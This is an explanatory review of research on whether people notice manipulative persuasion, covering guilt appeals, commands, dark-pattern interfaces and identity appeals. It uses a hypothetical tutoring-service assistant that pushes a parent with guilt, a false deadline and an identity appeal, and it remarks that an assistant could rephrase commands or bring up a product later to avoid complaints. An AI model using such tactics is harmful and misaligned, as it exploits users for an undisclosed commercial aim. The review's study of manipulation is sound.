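# Which manipulative persuasion tactics people notice in AI assistants, and which they miss

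## What it means to notice manipulation, and how studies measure it

AI assistants, including chatbots, shopping advisers and companion apps, can steer the people who use them. Some tactics are open, such as playing on guilt, setting a deadline or refusing to take no for an answer. Others are subtle, such as flattery, selective advice or appeals to the user's identity. The research draws on philosophy, consumer psychology and, more recently, experiments with the assistants themselves. Researchers study which tactics people notice, which they resist and which change what they do, but a study that answers one of these questions may not answer the other two.

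Suppose a mother asks an assistant whether to move her son from the basic to the premium plan of a homework-tutoring service. In one version, the assistant lists what the premium plan adds, then tells her that settling for less would let him down and that the discount ends at midnight. In the other, it gives the same list but ends with "As a parent like you would know, children need a routine, and the premium plan gives them one."

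The guilt and the deadline are overt pressure, a visible push to comply. The remark about parents is an identity appeal, which links a choice to a person's group or self-image. It contains no command or threat, and many readers would take it for friendliness. An assistant that claimed to be a parent would also be making an identity appeal, by claiming to belong to the same group as the person.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

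Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. Persuasion is usually the broader word, for attempts to shape what someone believes or does while leaving them free to refuse. Coercion takes that freedom away, typically with a threat.

Writers define persuasion and manipulation differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind and contrast it with manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups philosophical accounts of manipulation into three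 rough families, which define it as bypassing reason, tricking people into faulty beliefs or feelings, or pressuring them without quite coercing them. On the pressure account, manipulation falls between rational persuasion and coercion, as when a doctor makes it plain that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and this is the dispute that matters most for the question of noticing. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This definition fits misdirection and framing, as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate without mentioning the 10% death rate, but it fits guilt trips and nagging badly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they are hard not to notice.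 Some philosophers have answered that only the intention needs to be hidden. But a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do friends who press someone to smoke. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper that also criticises the account of manipulation as trickery, lists hidden influence among the accounts that counterexamples have seriously undermined.

The broader definition doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, so experiments can test whether people notice it. If hiding were required, the mother's guilt trip would stop being manipulation the moment its target saw through it, and nobody could ever notice manipulation while it was working. The broader definition also suits machines better. A language model may have no intention to hide anything, so El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on a user's decision-making. An assistant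 can still have a hidden aim, which is a goal that serves someone other than the user and that the user hasn't been told about.

Ordinary people do not share the philosophers' view that manipulation is hidden and persuasion is open. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to talk them into an unwelcome favour, and to rate 40 techniques the person might use. One seven-point scale ran from obvious intentions (1) to hidden ones (7). Guilt averaged 3.13 and a reminder of scarcity 3.19, while pointing out similarities between speaker and listener averaged 4.35 and being friendly and helpful 5.06. Participants also tended to rate the more harmful techniques as more obvious. The researchers had predicted the opposite from theory.

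The same ratings suggest that people can see an intention without calling it manipulative. People found guilt and the scarcity reminder about equally transparent, but in the researchers' cluster analysis, 130 of 160 ratings of guilt fell into a manipulative and coercive group, while 106 of 154 ratings of the scarcity reminder fell into a persuasive one. However, the raters judged descriptions of the techniques rather than experiencing them, and they knew from the instructions that someone wanted something.

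### Two theories of how people respond

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) set out to explain how people cope with persuasion attempts, which they thought earlier theories had ignored. Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about the aims and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and they use these beliefs to cope. In the tutoring case, the mother would read that she is letting her son down, wonder why a tutoring service would tell her so, and conclude that the line is there to sell the premium plan. She would then see it as a sales move instead of a comment on her son's schooling. Friestad and Wright called this shift a change of meaning.

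Her response is coping, which includes more than refusal. Depending on her own goals, such as decent tutoring at a fair price, she may discount the remark, think less of the service, hold out for a better offer, or buy anyway because the plan suits her. But she copes only if she first suspects a motive. Most adults have met hundreds of false deadlines in shops and have a theory about them. Far fewer are likely to have a theory about the phrase "a parent like you", and without one they would not suspect a motive behind it.

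The other theory concerns reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. The handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* restates its two assumptions, that people believe certain behaviours are theirs to choose and that a threat to such a freedom often moves them to restore it. They can restore that freedom by doing the opposite of what they are told, attacking the sender, or just rejecting the message.

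Brehm described reactance as a motivation, which is hard to observe directly. Dillard and Shen made it measurable in 2005 by combining self-reported anger and negative thoughts about a message into one index. They used the index in two parallel studies, one with messages urging students to floss and the other with messages urging them to drink less. The index fully mediated the effect of a threat to freedom on attitudes and intentions, so the threat had no further effect once the researchers had accounted for anger and counter-arguing. A threat to freedom therefore leads to anger and counter-arguing, which lead people to reject the message.

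Each link in that sequence is modest, so an assistant can annoy people and lose very little persuasive effect. In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, freedom-threatening language correlated at .21 with anger and at .17 with negative thoughts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect link. Anger in turn correlated at −.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts at −.18. Multiplying along each path gives a rough estimate of how forceful wording affects persuasion, about −.05 through anger and −.03 through negative thoughts. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found results that broadly fit the theory but varied a good deal from study to study. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the loss of persuasion in that analysis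 was consistent but relatively weak, and that using more words like "must" did not predict a stronger reaction.

Reactance also differs from persuasion knowledge in what triggers it. A leaflet that orders people to floss has no hidden motive and may be right, but it can still annoy readers. Anger at a pushy message is therefore weak evidence that the reader has noticed manipulation. A quiet tactic may not provoke reactance at all. The 2025 meta-analyses found practically no difference in anger between messages that stressed gains and those that stressed losses (r = −.03, from only six comparisons).

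### Recognition, resistance and effect

Recognition is noticing that a message is an attempt to steer, whether or not the person resists it. Resistance is refusing, discounting or acting against the attempt. People resist by arguing back, disparaging the source, getting angry or insisting that nothing could change their mind. The effect is the difference the tactic makes to what someone believes or does, compared with what would have happened without it. In the tutoring case, each of the three can be present or absent, in all eight combinations.

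| Noticed? | Resisted? | Worked? | What the mother does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | She sees the guilt trip, closes the chat and keeps the basic plan. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She objects to the guilt trip and turns down the annual contract, but takes a month of premium that she would not otherwise have bought. |
| Yes | No | Yes | She recognises the deadline as a sales trick and buys before midnight anyway, in case the discount is real. |
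| Yes | No | No | She sees the guilt trip, shrugs and buys the premium plan, as she had meant to all along. |
| No | Yes | No | She sees no tactic in the remark about parents, but doubts that the plan provides a routine and stays on basic. |
| No | Yes | Yes | She doubts the claim and buys a shorter term than the assistant suggested, unaware that the remark tipped her towards premium. |
| No | No | Yes | She takes the remark as friendliness and upgrades, though a plain list would have left her on basic. |
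| No | No | No | The remark passes her by, and she buys the plan she had already picked. |

Nobody can observe whether a tactic worked on one particular person, because nobody can see what the mother would have done if she had read only a plain list. Researchers instead assign people at random to different messages and compare the groups. Suppose 30% of those who see the plain list buy the premium plan, against 42% of those who also see the guilt line. The line then raised purchases by 12 percentage points, but researchers cannot tell which buyers bought because of it.

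Comparing people who noticed manipulation with people who did not doesn't help much either, because noticing was not randomly assigned. People who already disliked the service may have been both quicker to suspect manipulation and less inclined to buy.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) class an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a process harm, even if it fails, and a change for the worse in belief or behaviour as a separate outcome harm. They read the EU's AI Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

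### Four ways to measure recognition

The least intrusive method is to ask an open question, such as what the participant thought of the assistant, and count the answers that mention an attempt to steer. Since the question doesn't hint at manipulation, such an answer is good evidence that the participant noticed it. But leaving it out is poor evidence that they missed it. The mother may have been bothered by the deadline and still have written only that the assistant was quick.

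A yes/no question afterwards ("Did the assistant try to influence your choice?") identifies people who noticed and didn't say so, but it also draws a yes from people who suspected nothing until they read it. *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, a study of how consumers judge brands, shows that suspicion can be prompted in this way. When the researchers raised it, people who normally focus on gains reacted much like people who normally focus on avoiding losses. The question has to come after the choice, because the suspicion it raises may otherwise change the choice.

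Researchers can also ask participants to name the item that the assistant was promoting, which tests whether their suspicion is correct. The results need correcting for guesses, because with four products on offer, a quarter of people who suspected nothing would name the right one by chance. If 40% name it, the share who actually knew is about 20%, because (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. A correct answer shows only that someone saw which product the advice favored. The mother could name the premium plan without realizing that the word "parent" was helping to sell it.

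In the fourth method, people sort messages that researchers have already labelled as manipulative or clean. It is the only one of the four that can test many tactics quickly on the same person. But the participants are alert to manipulation, have nothing at stake, and are usually reading messages aimed at someone else, so they will probably notice more than they would in their own conversations. The labels are also debatable. A researcher who thinks manipulation must be hidden would label a blunt guilt trip as clean, and count participants who flagged it as wrong.

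Experimenters have used all four methods with AI assistants. The same people could easily score low on open comments and high on the yes/no question, so percentages from different methods are a poor basis for ranking tactics.

### Hits and false alarms

Sorting tasks also reveal a problem that affects every measure of recognition. The hit rate is the share of manipulative messages that a person flags as manipulative. The false-alarm rate is the share of messages that contain no manipulative tactic but that the person flags anyway.

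Hit rate, the share of manipulative messages a reader flags, is not enough to measure how well they detect manipulation, because someone who flagged every message without reading it would score 100%. Suppose two readers each judge 100 manipulative and 100 clean messages. Anna flags 70 of the manipulative messages and 60 of the clean ones, while Ben flags 40 and 5. Anna has a much higher hit rate, but only 54% of her 130 flags are correct, close to the 50% expected from flagging at random, compared with 89% of Ben's 45. Most of Anna's hits come from a readiness to suspect everything.

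Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separately measures a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of message and their tendency to say yes. The usual measure of the ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A person who cannot tell the messages apart scores zero. Anna's d′ is 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27, and Ben's is −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39.

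The gap matters more when manipulation is rare. If only 100 messages in 1,000 are manipulative, Anna flags 610 messages, of which about 11% are manipulative, while Ben flags 85, of which about 47% are. Ben still misses 60 of the 100 manipulative messages. Anna's habit of flagging more messages might be safer where a miss could cost someone their savings, but that doesn't make her any better at recognising manipulation.

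Some people seem to be warier than others in general. Muir and colleagues compared the 10% of their raters most prone to reactance with the 10% least prone. The more reactance-prone group rated techniques as slightly more harmful regardless of type, including appeals to logic. A training course or a warning label could also make people warier in general. If it moved them from Ben's numbers to Anna's, their hit rate would rise by 30 points, but they would become worse at telling manipulation from honest advice. A study that showed them only manipulative messages would measure only the higher hit rate, so the training or label would appear to work.

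## Advertising and interface experiments on pressure

Consumer researchers studied sales pressure long before people could shop through chatbots. In their experiments, they varied how obvious the seller's motive was, how hard the seller pushed and how much attention the customer had to spare. They mostly measured anger, liking or purchases, which are signs that people resisted a tactic or were swayed by it, so their evidence on whether people recognized the tactic is often indirect.

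### Obvious motives and busy customers

Advertisers often win attention with devices that have little to do with the product, such as withholding the sponsor's name until the end. Margaret Campbell argued in *When Attention-Getting Advertising Tactics Elicit Consumer Inferences of Manipulative Intent* (1995) that viewers weigh the time and attention such a device takes against what they get out of the advertisement. If the advertiser seems to gain far more than they do, they infer that it is trying to manipulate them, and the advertisement persuades them less. On this account, a lopsided exchange can be enough to make people suspicious of a tactic they have never seen before.

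Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when customers suspect a salesperson. They had a salesperson compliment a customer either before the purchase, when the motive for flattery is obvious, or after it, when there is much less motive. They also compared people in the customer's role with people who only observed the exchange. A customer has to follow the salesperson, think about the product and work out a reply, which leaves less attention for wondering about the salesperson's motives.

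When the motive came readily to mind, customers and observers both used it to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy customers were less suspicious than the observers and rated the salesperson as more sincere. A customer could take a compliment as kindness when an observer saw it as a sales trick. Most sorting tasks ask people to judge messages aimed at someone else, which puts them in the observer's position.

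Small details can make an advertiser's motive obvious. *Research by Amna Kirmani* describes an experiment in which a camera advertisement claimed that consumers had rated the camera's pictures above those of "the leading brand". People strongly suspected manipulation when the company had run the study itself and the advertisement gave no further information about the rival. They were moderately suspicious when the comparison was just as vague but an independent source, such as Consumer Reports, had run the study. They suspected very little when the advertisement had neither a company-run study nor a vague comparison.

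In this experiment, from the *Vigilant Against Manipulation* research, people who focus on avoiding losses were more suspicious than people who focus on gains when the cues to manipulation were moderate. When the cues were glaring or absent, the two groups judged the brand alike. A study that tests only blatant tactics, or only very subtle ones, could therefore miss this difference and conclude that everyone is equally good or equally bad at spotting manipulation.

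Recognising a sales tactic does not always make people trust the seller less. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson report four studies in which thinking about persuasion could make a seller more credible. Kellogg Insight explains in *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* that customers regard some tactics as inherently manipulative but see others, such as citing a third-party ranking, as legitimate and informative. Customers may therefore believe a seller more for citing a ranking, even when they know it is meant to make a sale.

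### Guilt

Guilt appeals are more overt than vague comparisons, and advertisers can vary their strength. Coulter and Pinto (1995), in *Guilt Appeals in Advertising*, tested low, moderate and high guilt appeals on 60 working mothers, a prime target for such advertisements. Moderate appeals made the mothers feel guiltier than low or high ones. But the stronger the appeal, the worse the mothers' attitudes became and the less charitably they explained the company's behaviour. Anger partly explained these reactions and also affected whether the mothers intended to buy.

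The strongest appeals therefore produced less guilt and more hostility than the moderate ones. The moderate appeals are harder to judge, because they made the mothers feel the most guilt but earned less goodwill than the mildest version.

It is less certain that guilt declines with the strongest appeals. *Note on guilt appeals in advertising* (1992) reports an experiment with 57 working mothers in which medium and high appeals both produced more guilt than a low one. Both samples are small for a comparison of three levels, and the two studies may have defined "medium" and "high" differently. The mothers' anger also does not show that they had recognised a tactic.

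### Commands

Many advertisements tell people what to do. In *Just do it! Why committed consumers react negatively to assertive ads*, Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) examined the September 2010 issues of ten large American magazines and found commands such as "Call now" in 515 of 718 advertisements (72%). Over 90% of those advertisements mentioned no practical consequence of ignoring the command.

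Whether a command puts people off may depend on how much they care about its aim. Ann Kronrod, Amir Grinstein and Luc Wathieu tested this in *Go Green! Should Environmental Messages Be So Assertive?* (2012), using three laboratory studies and a field experiment with Google advertisements. They compared forceful and gentler messages about saving water, recycling plastic and reducing pollution. People responded better to the forceful wording if they thought the issue was important, and to the gentler wording if they didn't. "You must save water" may sound suitably urgent to someone who already worries about drought, but bossy to someone who doesn't.

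Zemack-Rugar and her colleagues found that a brand's most loyal customers tolerate its commands least, the opposite of what one would expect by the same logic. In their first experiment, 162 online participants named a clothing brand to which they felt either committed or uncommitted, then saw an advertisement with its name in it. One version read "Winter Collection 2012", and the other added "Buy now!". The researchers repeated the comparison with other products and commands, and in one case asked 84 students how much of a $25 gift card they would allocate to the brand.

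| Measure | Command added | Committed customers, without → with the command | Uncommitted customers, without → with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for a clothing advertisement (1–7) | "Buy now!" | 4.37 → 3.48 | 4.46 → 4.24 |
| Money allocated to the brand (out of $25) | "Visit us!" | $13.91 → $7.37 | $4.79 → $5.96 |
| Liking for a personal hygiene brand (1–7) | "Buy now!" | 5.80 → 5.32 | 4.99 → 4.81 |
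| Liking for a personal hygiene brand (1–7) | "Buy from us!" | 5.80 → 4.73 | 4.99 → 5.10 |

None of the changes among uncommitted customers was statistically significant. Among committed customers, two words reduced the money they gave the brand by nearly half, although they still gave slightly more than uncommitted customers. The demand for loyalty, "Buy from us!", got the worst response, even though these customers were already loyal.

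In an experiment with 219 committed customers, adding "please" to a command did not make them like the brand more. Liking averaged 5.04 after "Buy now!" and 4.92 after "Please buy now!", compared with 5.62 after an advertisement with no call to action. It also averaged 5.62 after "Now is a good time to buy!", which recommends the same purchase at the same moment. An assistant that phrased its commands as observations like this could probably keep steering people with far fewer complaints.

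Zemack-Rugar and colleagues explain the reaction through guilt. Committed customers expect to feel guilty if they ignore the brand, the guilt makes them feel pressure to comply, and the pressure provokes reactance. They measured these steps in 115 people who saw a snack-bar advertisement reading "Like us on Facebook" and "Follow us on Twitter". The coefficients were 0.36 from commitment to guilt, 0.72 from guilt to pressure and −0.29 from pressure to liking. Multiplied together, they give an indirect effect of commitment on liking of about −0.08 on a seven-point scale, which is small and only just distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.218 to −0.003).

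The rest of the evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. For the key tests in Studies 1, 3 and 4, the paper reports p-values below .05, the usual threshold for significance, but the F statistics printed beside them correspond to p-values of about .058, .054 and .052. In Studies 3, 4 and 5, the main result also lost significance when the researchers stopped adjusting for how often people bought the brand, although in Study 4 the separate comparisons among committed customers remained significant. The politeness experiment provides stronger evidence, since its differences were clearer and did not depend on the adjustment.

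It is hard to tell whether these customers noticed manipulation. A further 195 people rated advertisements with commands as no less typical or expected than one without. In two of the experiments, people who saw a command were also no more inclined to say they would wonder why the brand was asking them to do something. Zemack-Rugar and her colleagues suppose that guilt makes customers suspicious of the brand's intentions, but they did not measure this step directly. They measured felt pressure, with items such as feeling that the brand was trying to make them do what it wanted. People seem to have felt pushed and disliked it, while regarding the push as ordinary advertising.

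These results may conflict with Kronrod's because the commands serve different goals. A person who worries about pollution shares the campaign's goal. A loyal customer can like a brand without sharing its goal of selling a coat today, and Zemack-Rugar and her colleagues note that even committed customers know brands are after profit. This explanation is a guess, since neither set of experiments compared a shared cause with a commercial one among the same people.

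### Interfaces that make refusal difficult

Software can make an offer much more tiresome to refuse than a printed advertisement, which a reader can dismiss by turning the page. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) studied interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into acting. The researchers randomly assigned just under 2,000 American adults to one of three versions of an offer for a data-protection service of doubtful value, which was free for six months and then carried a monthly fee.

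In the control version, people chose between "Accept" and "Decline". The mild version replaced these with a "recommended" button for accepting and a vaguer "Other options" button. People who clicked "Other options" could then refuse only by choosing a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. In the aggressive version, people who tried to refuse also had to view screens about identity theft, with a timer that kept them from moving on immediately, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

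In the control group, which saw a plain offer, 11.3% signed up, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group. The mild version did not make people measurably angrier than the plain offer did. The aggressive version left them in a distinctly worse mood but still brought in the most sign-ups.

Annoyed people also leave, so counting only those who stay can make a pushy design look more effective than it is. Here, though, 62 people would have had to leave for every 100 who stayed to bring the aggressive design's sign-up rate down to the mild design's. The anger and the sign-ups may also have come largely from different people, since anyone who accepted on the first screen never saw the later ones. An average for the whole group cannot show whether a particular user was furious and signed up anyway.

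Sign-ups were about the same whether the service cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month after the free period. If the mild version had merely drawn people's attention to something they wanted, the higher price should have put more of them off. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version than people with more. Because that version provoked no protest, a company that tracked only complaints would have seen no sign of a problem.

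The aggressive version combined warnings, delay and confusion, so we cannot credit its success to open pressure alone. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best. Loaded wording and claims that other people were signing up worked moderately well. Messages urging people to act at once did not increase sign-ups. Of these tactics, urgent messages are probably the easiest to recognise and trick questions among the hardest, because a person who saw through a trick question would answer it correctly.

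Obvious tactics can still work if they are persistent. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later paper by Strahilevitz with Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra, who built manipulative designs into the privacy settings of a video-streaming website. Many participants gave up private information even when the researchers had told them to protect their privacy as well as they could. Nagging worked by itself, although someone who has just refused a request will almost certainly notice when it is repeated.

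### Why anger and compliance can rise together

Anger tends to rise as a push gets stronger, whether the push is a guilt appeal, a command to a loyal customer or a series of extra screens, but compliance does not reliably fall. Zemack-Rugar's committed customers could easily act on their annoyance by giving the brand a lower rating or less of an imaginary budget. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants had to spend time and effort to refuse, and for some of them accepting was the quickest way to finish. Experiments in which refusing is easy will therefore tend to make pressure look self-defeating, and may be a poor guide to how people respond to products that make refusing hard.

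People probably need more spare attention to notice subtle tactics than blunt ones. It takes a moment's thought to realize that a compliment serves a sale, which is why Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers missed it. Reactance, as Zemack-Rugar and her colleagues describe it, arises automatically, with little deliberation. A distracted shopper might therefore resent being told "Buy now!" but like an assistant who compliments her taste. However, none of these experiments compared the two reactions in the same distracted people, and Campbell and Kirmani's results suggest that busy people also notice a motive when it is obvious enough.

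### From advertisements to conversations

An advertisement is usually the same for everyone, separate from what the reader came for, and unable to respond. An assistant can try to persuade users in the middle of giving help they asked for. On Campbell's account, that help should lower suspicion, since the user seems to be gaining more from the exchange than the other side. The user is also busy writing replies and thinking about a task, much like the busy customers in the shop. An assistant can also adapt to the user. If a guilt trip annoys someone, for example, it can drop that approach and bring up the same product three messages later as a friendly suggestion.

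Unlike someone reading a magazine advertisement, a chatbot user can ask why something is being recommended, ask for alternatives, and usually refuse in a few words. These protections weaken if the assistant keeps asking, or if it also controls what the user wants to do, such as cancelling a subscription.

Researchers could test three predictions by scripting an assistant and assigning users to different versions at random.

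Blunt wording should increase anger and awareness of the pressure more than it increases purchases, while making it harder to refuse should increase purchases. An experiment could separate these effects by pairing a blunt or gentle recommendation with a refusal that takes either one message or four. The prediction would fail if blunt wording increased purchases as much when refusing took one message as when it took four.

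Distraction should make an assistant's flattery seem more sincere only when the assistant's motive is unclear. To test this, half the users would do a second task during the chat, and half of each group would be told beforehand that the assistant earns a commission. Among users who aren't told about the commission, the distracted ones should find the flattery more sincere than the others do. Among those who are told, this difference should shrink or disappear.

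Users will probably resent commands most when they serve the company, and long-standing users will probably resent such commands more than new users do. "Go for your run now" probably won't bother a user who has asked for help with running, but "Renew your plan now" will probably lose the assistant some goodwill. If loyal users resented both commands equally, a difference in goals would no longer explain why Kronrod's committed environmentalists welcomed forceful language and Zemack-Rugar's committed customers did not.

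## Advertising experiments on identity appeals

Advertisers often address people as members of a group, such as parents, sports fans or environmentalists. Naming the group suggests that the product fits its members' needs. It can also draw on people's liking for their own group, and it lets them express who they are by buying. *When Identity Marketing Backfires* (Bhattacharjee, Berger and Menon, 2014) cites earlier experiments in which people who had their ethnicity in mind responded better to messages linking it with shampoo, detergent and airlines.

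Buyers can weigh whether a product suits their needs. If a sunscreen is gentle on children's skin, telling parents so helps them do that. The claim that responsible parents buy it adds no information about the sunscreen, and can only work by appealing to how parents want to see themselves.

### Mentioning an identity and defining it

Bhattacharjee and his colleagues distinguish identity appeals by how explicitly they link an identity to a choice. An identity-referencing message mentions the identity and leaves the person to make the link, as in "DirecTV. All the sports you love, all in one place." An identity-defining message states that people with that identity make that choice, as in "If you call yourself a sports fan, you gotta have DirecTV!"

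Earlier research implied that the explicit version should sell more because it makes the fit clearer, but the researchers predicted that it would sell less. They argued that a purchase expresses someone's identity only if that person feels the choice was their own. They called this feeling agency in identity expression, and argued that a slogan specifying what a sports fan must buy weakens it.

Fifty-nine marketing executives compared three headlines for Charlie's Soap, an environmentally friendly cleaner. The identity-defining headline called it "The only good choice for green consumers!", the identity-referencing one "A good choice for green consumers", and the neutral one "A good choice for consumers". Twenty-eight executives favored the identity-defining headline, 20 the identity-referencing one, and 11 the neutral one. The lead of 28 to 20 could easily be due to chance, but the executives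 also predicted that the identity-defining headline would make green consumers most likely to buy.

In a separate experiment, 243 students, staff and local residents each saw one of the headlines. First, some pictured themselves as a friend to the environment, listed two reasons why that identity mattered and wrote about an event involving it. The others did the same exercise about being a friend to their peers. In the environmental group, explicitly defining the identity did worse than leaving it out. The likelihood of buying averaged 3.45 out of 7 after the neutral headline, 4.36 after the light reference and 2.74 after the explicit definition. In the other group, the headline made no reliable difference.

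The green group's sense of agency followed the same pattern. When asked how far the soap let them freely express who they were, they averaged 3.55 after the neutral headline, 4.06 after the light reference and 3.07 after the explicit definition. This fits the researchers' explanation but does not prove it, because people who had lost interest in the soap for some other reason might also have said it didn't express who they were.

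Three further experiments changed the product and the audience:

- 162 American parents recalled two occasions when they had felt either certain or uncertain, then answered questions about their children, so that the feeling would carry over to their view of themselves as parents. The advertisement called a sunscreen either "great" for parents or the only one for a "responsible parent".
- 104 sports fans saw one of the two DirecTV slogans and filled in a questionnaire on how strongly they dislike restrictions on their freedom.
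- 308 men who had answered a survey for green consumers picked a sweatshirt from a company called Sustain. Some had instructions to "choose" from descriptions of finished sweatshirts. Others had instructions to "design" one from the same options, by picking the base colour, the fabric patch and the drawstring in separate steps.

| Audience | Likelihood of buying (1–7) after a light reference | After an explicit definition | Reliable difference? |
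|---|---|---|---|
| Soap: people thinking of themselves as green | 4.36 | 2.74 | Yes |
| Soap: people thinking about friendship | 3.69 | 3.78 | No |
| Sunscreen: parents who felt certain | 4.40 | 3.50 | Yes |
| Sunscreen: parents who felt uncertain | 3.73 | 4.44 | Yes |
| Television: fans who strongly dislike restrictions | 3.90 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Television: fans who mind restrictions less | 3.59 | 3.22 | No |
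| Sweatshirt: men who "chose" it | 4.28 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Sweatshirt: men who "designed" it | 4.02 | 4.15 | No |

The uncertain parents preferred the explicit message. People who doubt themselves as parents may welcome being told what good parents do, even if it leaves them less room to decide. Mild doubt was enough to produce this preference, since the uncertain group still rated their certainty at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 6.15 for the others.

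In the sweatshirt experiment, letting men design the sweatshirt step by step removed the backlash, while offering 16 sweatshirts instead of 4 had no effect. This suggests that people cared more about feeling that the choice was their own than about having more options. The evidence on felt agency was less clear this time, because designing raised it among men who saw the explicit slogan, but the increase was not reliably larger than among men who saw the light reference.

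### Who reacts worst, and to which words

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theory implies that people who care most about an identity will react worst when a slogan defines it, because their purchases express more of who they are and they lose more when buying starts to look like obedience. The soap experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers randomly assigned people to think about the environment or about friendship. It tested the effect of having an identity in mind, which is different from caring about it more. An article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business nevertheless presents the backlash as peculiar to green consumers. The researchers also mention a follow-up in which the backlash was stronger among people whose identity was more central to them, but their paper gives no figures for it.

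The effect of the identity appeal is also hard to separate from the effect of the pushy wording. Every identity-defining slogan contained either "only" or "gotta", and the DirecTV one amounts to an order, much like the assertive advertisements that annoyed loyal customers. No participants saw "The only good choice for consumers", which would have shown the effect of "only" by itself. People thinking about friendship did not mind the word, so it does not offend everyone, but people thinking about the environment may have been more likely to question whether one soap could be the only good choice.

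A second follow-up separately tested the word "only" and the phrase "the true green consumer" in place of "green consumers". "Only" lowered people's sense of agency, while "true" made the group sound narrower without lowering it. People seem to have objected more to the claim that only one brand was acceptable than to a strict definition of who is green.

All these results come from what people said they intended to do, and independent replications are hard to find. Recent work has moved to related questions. Tinlin (2025), in *Doing Isn't Enough*, reports that phrases such as "I am a runner" do more than phrases such as "I run" to strengthen behaviour that fits the identity. But people say these phrases about themselves, so the results do not show how people react when a seller defines an identity for them.

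### The feeling of being categorised

A slight reference to identity can also put people off. In *Calculators for Women*, Kim, Barasz and colleagues (2023) studied appeals that draw on a stereotype about a marginalised group. In one experiment, people chose between a purple and a green calculator for solving maths problems. According to the business-school magazine Acumen, 51% of women chose the purple one when neither was labelled, but only 24% did when it was labelled "for women" and the green one "for men".

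Kim and her colleagues attribute this to categorisation threat, the feeling of being reduced to a single category against one's will. The label contained no command or claim that real women use purple calculators. Its wording was about as mild as "A good choice for green consumers", which made people keener on the soap. One likely reason for the difference is that people choose to be green and an environmentally friendly soap serves that choice, while a purple calculator does nothing in particular for women.

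Other results from the same research support this explanation. A University of Virginia article reports that Asian consumers were less interested in a cooking oil labelled "for Asians", but about as interested in one "for Asians and food lovers" as in one with no such label. Black women were more likely to buy a shampoo when the label tied it to a real need, a sulfate-free formula that suits their hair, but not when the label complimented them. Esade's *Calculators for women?* says that positive stereotypes also reduced interest.

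*Why we like the Old Spice guy* (2012) describes research by White, Argo and Sengupta, who found that negative information about a social identity led some consumers to embrace products linked to that identity. Like the result for uncertain parents, this suggests that an identity appeal can be most effective when people feel insecure about the identity.

### Targeted advertisements as labels

Some people accept the category an advertiser puts them in and start to see themselves that way. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied advertisements targeted at people based on their online behaviour. In one of their experiments, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw an advertisement for a fictitious restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated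 American Classics". The researchers told some students they were seeing it because of their browsing, told others it was because of characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no reason.

Students who were told they saw the restaurant's advertisement because of their browsing were more likely than the others to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students who were told it was because of their age and gender were no more likely to say they would buy the voucher than students who were given no reason.

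Summers and his colleagues call such an advertisement an implied social label. The person infers that the advertiser saw something sophisticated in her behaviour, changes how she sees herself and acts to match. In The Conversation, the researchers compare this with a classic study in which people called "charitable" after donating became more likely to donate again. The new self-image can also affect behaviour other than buying the advertised product. In another experiment, a targeted advertisement for a green product made people more likely to give to an environmental cause. But the label has to be plausible. Advertisements for outdoor gear did not change how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves.

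The label worked only when people recognised that the advertiser had drawn a conclusion about them, so noticing the targeting made the advertisement more persuasive. Someone could easily notice the targeting without noticing that their view of themselves had changed.

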